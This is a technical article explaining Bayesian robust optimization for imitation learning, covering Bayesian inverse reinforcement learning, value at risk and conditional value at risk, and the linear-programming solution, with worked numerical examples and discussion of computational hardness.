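# Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning under reward uncertainty

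## Why an inferred reward leaves an agent uncertain, and how tail risk is measured

Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL) is a method for deciding how a robot or other artificial agent should act when it must infer its objective from demonstrations. Demonstrations almost never determine the objective, because many objectives would explain the same behaviour. BROIL assigns a probability to each plausible objective and looks for behaviour that scores well on average across them and still tolerably under the worst of them. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) introduced the method for problems with a finite number of situations and actions. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended it to tasks where positions and movements vary continuously. The candidate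 objectives and their probabilities come from inverse reinforcement learning, and the measure of performance under the worst candidates comes from finance.

### Rewards, policies and demonstrations

The usual model of a task with a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action. It also has a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards, and ordinary planning means finding a policy with the highest return.

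For a fixed policy, the return is linear in the reward. Let u(s, a) be the policy's occupancy, the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of u(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, where r(s, a) is the reward. Often the reward is itself a weighted sum of features, such as "on grass" or "at the target", with a weight vector w. The return is then w · μ, where μ holds the policy's feature counts, the expected discounted total of each feature.

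In imitation learning, an agent must learn a task by observing a demonstrator, without being given a reward function. Behavioural cloning treats this as supervised learning and copies the demonstrator's action in each state, which gives little guidance in states the demonstrator never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the demonstrator's reward function and then plans with it. Ramachandran and Amir argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that a reward function is a compact description of the task that still applies when the environment changes, so the agent can compute a new policy for the new environment.

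Suppose a delivery robot learns from a person who guides it to various targets, keeps to dirt paths where possible, and cuts across grass when the detour would be long. IRL can estimate from this how bad grass is compared with dirt. The robot is then sent to work somewhere that also has lava. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of this example in which an engineer writes the reward by hand and never thinks of lava. Since there was no lava where the robot learned, every policy there has a lava feature count of zero, and the lava weight has no effect on the total reward. Weights of −100, 0 and +5 therefore fit the demonstrations equally well. Even a thousand more demonstrations on the same dirt and grass would not help the robot choose between them, but one in which the person walked around a patch of lava would narrow the range of plausible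 lava weights considerably.

Ambiguity has sources other than new terrain. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who brought IRL into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used the term degeneracy for the problem that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, because every policy is optimal for it. Doubling a reward function also leaves its optimal policies unchanged. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that fixing the overall size of the weights rules out the zero reward and rescaled copies but can still leave infinitely many candidates. Ramachandran and Amir give a small example in which an expert keeps returning to one state, where its action leads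 at random back to the same state or to either of two others. The expert may value any of the three.

Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit the observed policy, picking one that separates it as sharply as possible from other policies. This discards the information that other rewards fit equally well.

### A probability for every reward hypothesis

Bayesian IRL keeps that information. Call each candidate reward function R a reward hypothesis, and give it a prior probability P(R). After demonstrations D, a list of state-action pairs, Bayes' rule gives the reward posterior:

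P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

The likelihood P(D | R) needs a model of how a person with reward R would behave. Ramachandran and Amir assume someone who aims at high return and sometimes slips. Let Q(s, a; R) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally under R from then on. The probability of a demonstrated action is a softmax, or Boltzmann, function of these values, and the likelihood multiplies over the demonstrated pairs:

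P(D | R) = ∏ over (s, a) in D of exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; R))

where b runs over all the actions available in s. The parameter β expresses how much faith to put in the demonstrator. At β = 0 the model has the person acting at random, and demonstrations carry no information. As β grows, the model allows fewer and fewer mistakes. Take a state with two actions whose values differ by 0.1. With β = 1 the demonstrator picks the better one 52% of the time, with β = 10 about 73%, and with β = 50 over 99%. A demonstrated action that looks slightly wrong under some hypothesis therefore barely counts against it at β = 1, and nearly eliminates it at β = 50. (The numbers also depend on the units of reward, so β means little until one fixes the scale.)

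This posterior has no closed form, so practitioners sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The sampler starts at some reward hypothesis and proposes a small random change to it. It then computes the ratio of the new hypothesis's posterior to the old one's. If the ratio exceeds one, it moves to the new hypothesis; otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the ratio. The normalizing constant cancels in this ratio. After many steps, the sampler visits hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. In the BROIL experiments, Brown and colleagues used β = 10, rescaled every proposed weight vector to length one, discarded the first 500 samples and kept every fifth one after that.

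Computing Q takes the most work, since each proposed reward requires solving an MDP. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces this work by keeping the current optimal policy from step to step. After a small change in the reward, that policy is usually still optimal or needs only a few updates. They also prove that, with a uniform prior and suitably bounded rewards, the number of sampling steps grows only about as the square of the number of states. Each step still involves planning, which limits the method to modestly sized problems. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler with much simpler computation at each step, which scales better than PolicyWalk and handles continuous state spaces.

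Evidence about the reward can also come from sources other than demonstrated actions. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) obtain a posterior over rewards from pairwise judgements of which demonstration was better. Their method, Bayesian REX, solves no MDP during inference and draws 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a reward function written by a designer as evidence about the true reward. They give high probability to any candidate reward under which the designer's function would have produced good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind.

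### Planning for the average reward, or for the worst

An agent with a posterior over reward functions must still choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, to minimize the average loss of return over the posterior, the agent should plan as if the mean reward function were the true one. This works because return is linear in the reward, so a policy's average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward. The agent can therefore use any ordinary planner.

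Planning with the mean reward is convenient, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that it ignores the uncertainty obtained through inference. Some invented numbers for the robot at the edge of the unfamiliar ground show the effect. Under hypotheses holding 95% of the posterior, the ground is harmless and crossing gains 2 units of return over walking round. Under the other 5%, crossing comes out 20 units worse. The average gain is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9, so the robot crosses. Planning for the single most probable reward (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate) is cruder still. If the possible damage rises from 20 to 1,000, the mean-reward planner turns back, but the MAP planner still crosses because the most probable hypothesis has not changed. Ramachandran and Amir also object to MAP because these posteriors usually have several peaks and the highest one represents them poorly.

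By the theorem, the mean-reward planner is not wrong to cross at 0.9 if the numbers capture everything people care about. But in some settings people will not accept a one-in-twenty chance of serious harm in exchange for a small average gain. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a car that detects a strange object on the road should slow down or change lanes, but a vacuum cleaner that meets a strange pattern on the floor can carry on.

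The opposite approach is to plan for the worst case with a max-min method, which takes a set of admissible reward functions and chooses the policy whose lowest return over the set is highest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this with reward functions sampled from their posterior, and their simulated robot learned to avoid lava even though its designer had specified no penalty for it. They noted the drawback that the same robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. Max-min methods do not account for how probable each reward function in the set is.

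Brown and Niekum calculated how much worse than the demonstrator a policy could be under any reward whose weights have absolute values summing to one. This worst-case bound equals the largest difference between the two policies' counts for any single feature, because the worst reward puts all its weight on that feature. The bound stays the same even if the demonstrations make that reward very improbable. A bound that used the posterior was tighter in their grid-navigation and driving tests. Worst-case reasoning can also make an agent too cautious, and Brown and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway.

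Another weakness of max-min planning is that its choice can depend on where each feature's zero point is set, which is usually arbitrary. Adding the same constant vector to the features of every option can change which one a max-min planner picks, though it never affects a planner that maximizes mean reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider two actions and shift the features so that the second has all zeros. The second action then scores 0 under every hypothesis, so the first can win only if it is better under all of them. They addressed this by measuring reward relative to a reference, and of the ones they tried, the average feature counts from the training environment worked best. Any measure based only on bad hypotheses has the same problem, including the one BROIL uses.

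### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Averaging a policy's return over only the worst part of the posterior is a middle ground between using the full average and using the single worst case. For a fixed policy, let X be the return under a reward hypothesis drawn from the posterior. X is uncertain because the true reward is uncertain, and higher values are better. The tail is the worst 1 − α of probability, where the tail level α is typically 0.9 or more.

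Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of the tail. Formally it is the largest x for which P(X ≥ x) is at least α. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return within the tail. For a continuous distribution one can write it as E[X | X ≤ VaR], the mean of everything at or below the edge. MCMC delivers a finite list of hypotheses, each carrying a lump of probability, and on such a list that expression can give the wrong answer. A formula due to R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev works for both:

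CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − E(σ − X)₊ / (1 − α) ]

Here (σ − X)₊ is the amount by which X falls short of a threshold σ, or zero if it does not fall short. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, wrote the formula for financial losses, where higher values are worse, so their version has a minimum in place of the maximum. They assumed distributions without jumps and left those with jumps to a later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

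When σ is at the edge of the tail, the formula gives the tail average, because dividing the overall expected shortfall below σ by 1 − α gives the average shortfall among tail outcomes, and subtracting that from σ gives the average of those outcomes. Raising σ by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and the subtracted term by P(X < σ) / (1 − α) times as much. The expression therefore rises while P(X < σ) is less than 1 − α and falls once it is greater, so its maximum is at the edge of the tail.

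Take ten equally probable reward hypotheses under which a policy returns −20, −4, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The mean is 2. With α = 0.8 the tail is the worst two, and their average is −12. The formula agrees:

| σ | E(σ − X)₊ | σ − E(σ − X)₊ / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | −20 |
| −4 | 1.6 | −12 |
| 1 | 2.6 | −12 |
| 3 | 3.2 | −13 |
| 10 | 8.0 | −30 |

Every σ from −4 to 1 attains the maximum, and VaR is the upper end of that interval, 1, since eight of the ten returns are at least 1. The continuous definition would have averaged the three returns at or below 1, giving −7.7. At α = 0.85 the tail holds one and a half hypotheses, so CVaR counts all of the −20 and half of the −4 and comes to −14.7. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this as splitting the atom of probability at VaR. The two older ways of planning correspond to the ends of the α scale, since CVaR is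 the mean of the whole posterior at α = 0 and, with ten hypotheses, the single worst return at α = 0.9 or above.

If the −20 becomes −200, VaR at α = 0.8 is still 1, because it depends only on where the tail begins, but CVaR drops from −12 to −102. That is reason enough for an agent facing rare, catastrophic outcomes to prefer CVaR. CVaR is also never higher than VaR, so a policy with a good CVaR has a VaR at least as good.

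VaR is also much harder to optimize than CVaR. With finitely many hypotheses, maximizing VaR means choosing a set of hypotheses to ignore, with total probability up to 1 − α, and then maximizing the worst return among the rest. This is a routine calculation for any one set, but the number of possible sets grows very quickly with the number of hypotheses. Suppose there are three equally probable hypotheses and α = 2/3. Policy A returns −9, 1 and 1 under the three, and policy B returns 1, −9 and 1. Each has a VaR of 1, because its one bad hypothesis can be ignored. An equal mixture of the two policies returns −4, −4 and 1, so its VaR is −4. Because the mixture has a lower VaR than either policy, a search that makes small improvements can get stuck on either side of it. CVaR is −9 for each pure policy and −4 for the mixture, so the hedged policy scores better. In general, CVaR is a concave function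 of the policy's occupancy, so any local maximum is also the global maximum.

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) states that maximizing VaR, the return guaranteed at a set confidence level, is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. The hardness depends on the kind of uncertainty. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) found some forms efficiently solvable and others highly intractable. Normally distributed returns are easier to handle because both VaR and CVaR reduce to the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, but a posterior sampled from demonstrations need not produce such returns.

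A policy that returned 1.5 under all ten hypotheses of the earlier example would have a mean of 1.5, lower than the table policy's 2, but its CVaR would also be 1.5, far better than the table policy's −12. BROIL's objective is a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR, so the weight determines which policy scores higher.

### Uncertainty about the goal and chance in the world

The X in these formulas is an expected return, which already averages over chance events while the policy runs. The remaining risk is epistemic, meaning it comes from not knowing the true reward function. Aleatoric risk comes from chance in the environment, such as a wheel slipping or another driver braking. Either risk can exist without the other. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of +10 or −10 on a fair coin flip, and every reward hypothesis agrees on those values. Its expected return is 0 under each hypothesis, so its CVaR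 over the posterior is also 0, however much the individual outcomes vary. A robot that drives with perfect precision over ground of unknown value faces no aleatoric risk but a great deal of epistemic risk. More demonstrations can reduce epistemic risk, but they don't make the coin flip less random.

Most earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning dealt with randomness or uncertainty in the environment's dynamics and assumed the reward was known. Risk-sensitive imitation methods mostly assume a cautious demonstrator and try to reproduce that person's attitude to chance events. Javed and colleagues see no clear way to adapt these methods to uncertainty over the reward. An agent that maximizes CVaR over a reward posterior, by contrast, hedges against having misunderstood its task, but it gets no extra protection from bad luck in a task it has understood.

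## The objective and its exact solution by linear programming

BROIL chooses the policy π that maximizes

λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[ψ(π, R)]

R is a reward hypothesis drawn from the posterior, and ψ(π, R) measures how well the policy π does if R is the true reward. The mean and the CVaR of ψ are both taken over the posterior. The trade-off weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The objective is the CVaR alone at λ = 0 and the mean alone at λ = 1. In the latter case, if ψ is the return, BROIL reduces to the mean-reward planning of Ramachandran and Amir.

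In the earlier example, the robot gains 2 units by crossing unfamiliar ground under 95% of the posterior and loses 20 under the other 5%. Let ψ be the gain relative to walking around. Crossing has a mean of 0.9 and, at α = 0.95, a CVaR of −20, while walking around scores 0 on both. The robot therefore crosses if 0.9λ − 20(1 − λ) is positive, which requires λ above about 0.96. At α = 0.9, the tail covers 10% of the posterior and crossing gains 2 units in half of it, so the CVaR of crossing rises to −9 and a λ of 0.91 is enough.

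### Return and baseline regret

Brown and colleagues propose two choices for ψ. One is the policy's return under R. The other is baseline regret, which is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same R. Regret usually means a loss, but here higher is better. A baseline regret of 3 means that the policy's return is 3 higher than the demonstrator's if R is the true reward function.

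At λ = 1 the choice makes no difference. The demonstrator's mean return is a constant, so subtracting it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It can change the tail, though, because the hypotheses with the lowest returns need not be the ones under which the policy falls furthest behind the demonstrator. Suppose there are three equally probable hypotheses and α = 2/3, so that the tail is the single worst one:

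| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from copying the demonstrator | −10 | 4 | 4 | −0.67 | −10 |
| Return of an alternative policy | −8 | 0 | 6 | −0.67 | −8 |
| Baseline regret from copying | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline regret of the alternative | 2 | −4 | 2 | 0 | −4 |

The two policies have the same mean. For any λ below 1, BROIL prefers the alternative when ψ is return and copying when ψ is baseline regret. With return, BROIL guards only against hypothesis 1, because both policies do badly under it, even though the alternative gains only 2 units over copying there. With baseline regret, BROIL guards against hypothesis 2, where the alternative does 4 units worse than copying.

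Baseline regret also deals with the arbitrary zero point that troubles other worst-case measures. Adding the same constant vector to the features everywhere raises the policy's feature counts and the demonstrator's by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels it. (Demonstrations that stop early leave a remainder, because their counts miss the later steps.)

An agent rarely has the demonstrator's full policy, so Brown and colleagues estimate the demonstrator's feature counts from recorded trajectories. They sum the features along each trajectory, discounting those at step t by γᵗ, and average the totals. The dot product of this average with a hypothesis's weight vector is the demonstrator's estimated return under that hypothesis. A task usually has far fewer features than state-action pairs, which makes this estimate more accurate than one built from the demonstrator's occupancies.

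### Occupancies in place of policies

Searching directly over action probabilities is difficult even when the reward is known, because return is not a concave function of those probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two routes to a goal. An agent reaches the goal if it always takes action 1 or always takes action 2, but ends in a dead end if it switches between them. Averaging these two policies state by state gives an agent that flips a coin at each step and fails half the time, even though each policy alone always succeeds.

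Averaging the occupancies of the two policies works much better, because the result describes an agent that flips a coin once at the start and then always follows the chosen route to the goal. BROIL therefore searches over occupancies and computes the action probabilities afterwards.

A list of numbers u(s, a) has to satisfy some conditions to be the occupancy of a real policy. None of the numbers can be negative, and the time spent in each state must match the rate at which the agent arrives there. For every state s′,

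Σ_a u(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) · u(s, a)

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The left side is the discounted time the agent spends in s′. The right side adds the chance of starting there to the discounted flow from all other states and from s′ itself. These equations are the Bellman flow constraints. Summing them over all states shows that the occupancies always total 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95.

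Any non-negative solution of the flow constraints is the occupancy of some policy, and dividing recovers that policy:

π(a | s) = u(s, a) / Σ_b u(s, b)

This expression is 0/0 in any state the agent never visits. Grand-Clément assigns equal probability to every action in such states, since the choice there has no effect on return.

Return is the dot product of the occupancies and the rewards, so planning for a known reward means maximizing a linear function under linear constraints, which is a linear program. This classic formulation long predates BROIL.

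### One slack variable for each hypothesis

BROIL computes the return under each of N reward hypotheses as a dot product with the same u. The mean is a weighted sum of these returns, so it is also linear in u. For CVaR, Brown and colleagues use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which includes the shortfall below a threshold σ. The shortfall isn't linear because it has a kink at zero.

A standard device removes the kink. Give each hypothesis i a slack variable zᵢ, and require zᵢ to be at least σ − ψᵢ and at least zero, where ψᵢ is the policy's performance under hypothesis i. Each zᵢ enters the objective with a negative sign, so maximization pushes it down until it meets the larger of the two limits, which is exactly the shortfall. With pᵢ as the posterior probability of hypothesis i, the whole program is to choose u, σ and z to maximize

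λ Σᵢ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ) · [ σ − Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α) ]

subject to

- the flow constraint for every state
- zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ for every hypothesis
- u ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0

Here ψᵢ = Σ u(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a) − bᵢ. The constant bᵢ is zero when the measure is return and the demonstrator's return under hypothesis i when it is baseline regret. The program therefore has the same structure under both measures, and only the constants bᵢ change.

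The slack term in the objective takes a minus sign, as in Brown and colleagues' main text. The standard form in their appendix mistakenly has a plus. With a plus and λ below 1, raising any zᵢ would raise the objective without limit, so the problem would have no optimal solution.

Another of Grand-Clément's examples is small enough to solve by hand. An agent has one state and two actions, left and right. Under hypothesis 1, left gives a reward of 1 per step and right gives 0. Under hypothesis 2, the rewards are swapped. The hypotheses are equally probable, γ = 0.9, and α = 0.5. The flow constraint requires the two occupancies to add up to 10. The return equals the occupancy of left under hypothesis 1 and the occupancy of right under hypothesis 2, so the mean return is 5 whatever the agent does. Always going left gives returns of 10 and 0, so its CVaR is 0. Occupancies of 5 and 5 give a CVaR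 of 5, with σ = 5 and both slacks at zero. This solution is optimal for any λ below 1, and dividing the occupancies by 10 gives a policy that picks each action half the time.

Ordinary planning never needs a randomized policy, because it maximizes a linear function of u. The valid occupancies form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, and a linear function always has a maximum at a corner. The CVaR term can move the maximum away from the corners, so BROIL policies are often random in some states.

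A BROIL policy can also depend on p₀, the distribution over starting states, so a user who gets p₀ wrong may get a policy that hedges poorly. When the reward is known, there is a policy that is best from every starting state. Grand-Clément shows that this can fail when the reward is uncertain. In his example, an agent certain to start in one state should avoid a particular action there. If it is equally likely to start in either that state or a second one, it should take the action half the time, because the action does well under the same rewards that make the second state bad.

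BROIL fixes the policy before the agent acts. In the left-right example, an agent that could see its rewards would try one action, learn which hypothesis was true and then earn 1 on every later step, for an expected return of 9.5 instead of 5. BROIL does not account for this possibility, which is reasonable for an imitation learner that never observes rewards but underestimates how well a robot could do if its owner will correct it after the first mistake.

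For S states, A actions and N hypotheses, the program has S · A + N + 1 variables, consisting of S · A occupancies, N slacks and σ. It has S equality constraints and N inequality constraints, and every variable except σ must be non-negative. A grid of 60 by 60 cells with four moves per cell and 2,000 hypotheses would have 14,400 + 2,000 + 1 = 16,401 variables and 5,600 constraints. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size.

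Using fewer hypotheses makes the program smaller but leaves fewer of them in the tail. At α = 0.99, only 20 of 2,000 equally weighted hypotheses fall in the tail, and CVaR is the average of those 20. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, tested how well 1,000 samples identify the better of two actions when the rewards have fat tails and one action is better by a constant. Ranking the actions by estimated VaR picked the right one more often than ranking them by estimated CVaR, which is partly why they use VaR in their model. Their result is a good reason to be cautious about small samples, but VaR lacks the concavity that makes BROIL easy to solve for any sampled posterior.

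### Why uncertain transitions are harder

Every reward hypothesis in BROIL has the same dynamics. The flow constraints contain transition probabilities but no rewards, so a single list of occupancies applies to all N hypotheses. If the transition probabilities are uncertain too, each candidate model has its own flow constraints, and one policy has different occupancies under each model. For those occupancies to come from the same policy, the ratios u(s, a) / Σ_b u(s, b) must be equal across models. This constraint is nonlinear and makes the problem non-convex.

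*Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) studies the same weighted sum of mean and CVaR with known rewards and uncertain transitions, and shows that finding the best policy is NP-hard. For small problems, it uses a program with a binary variable for each action in each state. These variables ensure that the policy is the same for every transition model, but restrict the search to deterministic policies.

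The problem is hard even with only two candidate models. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows this using a list of whole numbers. For each number, the agent chooses whether to add it to its cost under model 1 or its cost under model 2. To keep the larger total as low as possible, the agent must split the list as evenly as it can, and deciding whether a perfectly even split exists is a well-known NP-hard problem. An agent that may randomize could avoid this difficulty by flipping a coin for each number, so Li adds a further decision in each round that makes any coin flip increase the cost. Li also constructs a case in which a policy is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall, so a method that improves a policy by small steps can get stuck there.

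The version of Li's puzzle without coin flips also works with two reward functions in place of two transition models. BROIL's program can be solved efficiently only because it allows randomized policies; the problem becomes NP-hard if policies must be deterministic. This matters in fields where people object to leaving a decision to chance. Lobo and colleagues give the example of medicine, where randomizing treatment outside a trial may be unethical.

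Researchers handling uncertain transitions usually assume rectangularity, meaning that the worst transition probabilities in one state can occur regardless of those in other states. This allows planning to proceed state by state, but it makes the agent more pessimistic, because the agent prepares for the worst in every state at once even if no plausible model combines them. Brown and colleagues need no such assumption for uncertain rewards. Grand-Clément attributes the difference to return being linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities.

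### CVaR as a pessimistic reweighting of the posterior

CVaR has a second description, which mathematicians call its dual. Imagine an opponent who may change the probabilities of the hypotheses and wants the policy's mean performance to be as low as possible. The opponent can't give any hypothesis more than its original probability divided by 1 − α. The lowest mean the opponent can reach is the CVaR:

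CVaR = min over q of Σᵢ qᵢψᵢ, where Σᵢ qᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ / (1 − α)

Grand-Clément and *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) both give this formula. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies the same cap to a continuous posterior, where it limits how much the density can increase at any point.

The opponent does best by giving the worst hypothesis as much weight as its cap allows, then the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to one. The weighted hypotheses then cover exactly the worst 1 − α of the original probability. In the earlier list of ten equally probable hypotheses, the two lowest returns were −20 and −4. At α = 0.8 the cap is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, so each of those two gets half the weight and the mean is −12. At α = 0.85 the cap is two thirds, so −20 gets two thirds of the weight and −4 gets the remaining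 third, which gives a mean of −14.7. Both means match the earlier calculations.

A max-min method corresponds to an opponent with no cap, who can put all the weight on one hypothesis, however improbable. With the cap at α = 0.95, a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.001 can get a weight of at most 0.02. It can still dominate the result if the loss under it is enormous, but its maximum weight is proportional to its probability.

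The full objective has the same form. Lobo and colleagues prove this for uncertain transitions, and the algebra is identical for rewards. In BROIL's notation, λ is the weight on the mean, whereas Lobo and colleagues use λ for the weight on CVaR. With BROIL's λ, the opponent must give hypothesis i a weight between λpᵢ and pᵢ(1 − λα) / (1 − α). At λ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, the opponent gives the two worst of the ten hypotheses a weight of 0.3 each and the other eight 0.05 each. The policy's score is then −5, halfway between its mean of 2 and its CVaR of −12. As λ rises to 1, both limits approach pᵢ, and at λ = 1 the opponent must give each hypothesis exactly that weight.

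This reading also implies that the BROIL policy is optimal for a single reward function, a pessimistic average of the hypotheses. Grand-Clément proves that it makes no difference whether the agent or the opponent moves first when the possible rewards form a closed, bounded and convex set, as the reweighted averages of N hypotheses do. The pessimistic average weights the hypotheses by the opponent's distribution instead of the original posterior, which mean-reward planning uses.

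An ordinary planner that maximizes this pessimistic average might still miss the BROIL policy. In the left-right example, the average reward is 0.5 for each action, so every policy maximizes it, including the one that always goes left and earns nothing under hypothesis 2. The linear program finds the policy that also performs well when the opponent changes the weights.

Solving the program also gives the opponent's weights. A solver computes a multiplier for each constraint, and dividing the multipliers of the N hypothesis constraints by 1 − λ gives the weights qᵢ in the CVaR term. A designer can inspect these weights to see which reward hypotheses the policy protects against.

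Limiting the opponent in other ways gives different risk measures. For example, the entropic risk measure replaces the cap with a penalty that grows as the new weights move away from the posterior. Brown and colleagues note that BROIL extends to such measures, although the problem then becomes a convex program instead of a linear one.

### Running time and scale

Brown and colleagues timed the program on a consumer laptop with the standard solver in SciPy, a scientific library for Python. Solving a 60-by-60 grid, which has 3,600 states, took 119.34 seconds on average. They also scaled up a machine-maintenance problem, first adding states while keeping 200 hypotheses, then adding hypotheses while keeping 100 states. They report that instances with thousands of either are easy to solve. Their public code includes the scripts for these tests.

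For comparison, the paper cites a CVaR method that took two hours on a grid of similar size. But that method solves a different problem, guarding against randomness in the environment when the reward is known, and the two-hour run was done years earlier. The 119-second runtime is more useful on its own, as evidence that ordinary hardware can handle a few thousand states. It excludes the time needed to infer the posterior, which may well be longer.

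The conference reviewers who assessed the paper by Brown and colleagues in 2020 complained mainly about scale. One called the experiments "a bit toy and small-scale". Another wrote that readers had to use their general knowledge of linear programming to guess how well the method scales, and suggested trying it as a planner on large problems with a hand-written distribution over rewards, which would avoid the computation needed for inference. A third pointed out that the number of variables, S · A, becomes huge in a large state space and asked for a version with a parametrized policy.

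The timing results partly address this. They make it credible that the method can handle thousands of states, but they don't extend to tasks in which the number of states grows exponentially. A robot arm with seven joints, each in one of ten positions, has ten million states, without counting velocities or objects. Ruan and colleagues met a similar limit with their own occupancy-based program and designed a specialized algorithm that was faster than a commercial solver on large instances, but even a faster solver needs a variable for every state and action.

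The same reviewer doubted that real rewards are linear in a set of features. This objection applies less to the linear program itself, which requires only a number rᵢ(s, a) for each hypothesis, state and action. Those numbers can come from a neural network or any other nonlinear function. Linear features matter mainly for estimating the demonstrator's return from a few trajectories.

The linear program requires finite sets of states and actions and known transition probabilities. If the transition probabilities are estimated from data, the program treats the estimate as exact and protects only against errors in the reward. The policy-gradient version replaces the table of occupancies with a parametrized policy and learns from sampled trajectories. It therefore needs neither a finite state space nor known transition probabilities, but it is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

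## How the solution moves between copying the demonstrator and pursuing return

The linear program gives an optimal policy for each choice of the trade-off weight λ and the tail level α. When the performance measure is baseline regret, a low λ keeps the policy close to the demonstrator's, and a high λ lets it depart from the demonstrated behaviour to get a better average. When the measure is return, a low λ also makes the policy cautious, but it may look nothing like the demonstrator's.

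### The limiting cases

At λ = 1, both measures lead to the policy that is optimal for the mean reward. At λ = 0, only the tail counts. The return version then maximizes the policy's average return over the reward hypotheses where it does worst. The baseline-regret version instead maximizes the policy's margin over the demonstrator in the hypotheses where that margin is smallest.

When the tail level α is 0, the CVaR equals the mean, so λ has no effect. When α is close to 1, setting λ = 0 gives a max-min method over the sampled hypotheses. λ also matters less as evidence accumulates, because the mean and the CVaR coincide once each policy's performance is the same under all the remaining hypotheses.

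Between the extremes, raising λ never lowers the mean of the optimal policy and never raises its CVaR. The policies that BROIL selects for λ strictly between 0 and 1 all lie on the efficient frontier, the set of policies for which neither number can rise without the other falling. At a given λ, a change of policy that raises the mean is worthwhile if it lowers CVaR by less than λ/(1 − λ) units for each unit added to the mean. This threshold is 1 at λ = 0.5, 9 at λ = 0.9 and 19 at λ = 0.95, so most of the movement towards risk-neutral behaviour can happen between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

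### Copying scores zero under every hypothesis

For rewards that are linear in features, baseline regret under a weight vector w is

ψ = w · (μ_policy − μ_demonstrator)

where the two μ's are the feature counts of the policy and the demonstrator. A policy that reproduces the demonstrator's feature counts exactly makes the bracket zero, and ψ is then zero whatever w is. Its mean is zero, its CVaR is zero, and so is its BROIL objective at every λ and α. BROIL maximizes that objective over all policies, including this one, so the optimum can't be below zero.

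Since CVaR never exceeds the mean, an objective of at least zero requires a mean of at least zero. The BROIL policy therefore does no worse than the demonstrator on average over the posterior, at any λ. At λ = 0, the CVaR is also at least zero. Because VaR is at least as high as CVaR, the policy then matches or beats the demonstrator with posterior probability of at least α. When λ is above 0, the CVaR can be negative, falling as low as −λ/(1 − λ) times the mean gain. At λ = 0.9, for example, a policy that beats the demonstrator by 1 on average may trail it by an average of 9 in the tail.

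These statements are about the posterior, and the true reward may lie in its tail or outside it altogether. Exact copying is safer because it scores zero relative to the demonstrator even under rewards outside the posterior, provided they depend on the same features. Once the policy departs from the demonstrator, its score depends on the posterior being right.

The argument also requires that the demonstrator's feature counts are known and that some policy can attain them. Neither is certain when the counts come from a few recorded trajectories. For example, suppose an icy patch causes a slip one time in five. If the demonstrator crosses it once without slipping, the recorded counts include no slips, and no policy that crosses the patch can match them on average. The same problem arises if the demonstration starts next to the goal but the robot has to start anywhere on the map. In such cases,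 every available policy may have negative baseline regret under some or all hypotheses.

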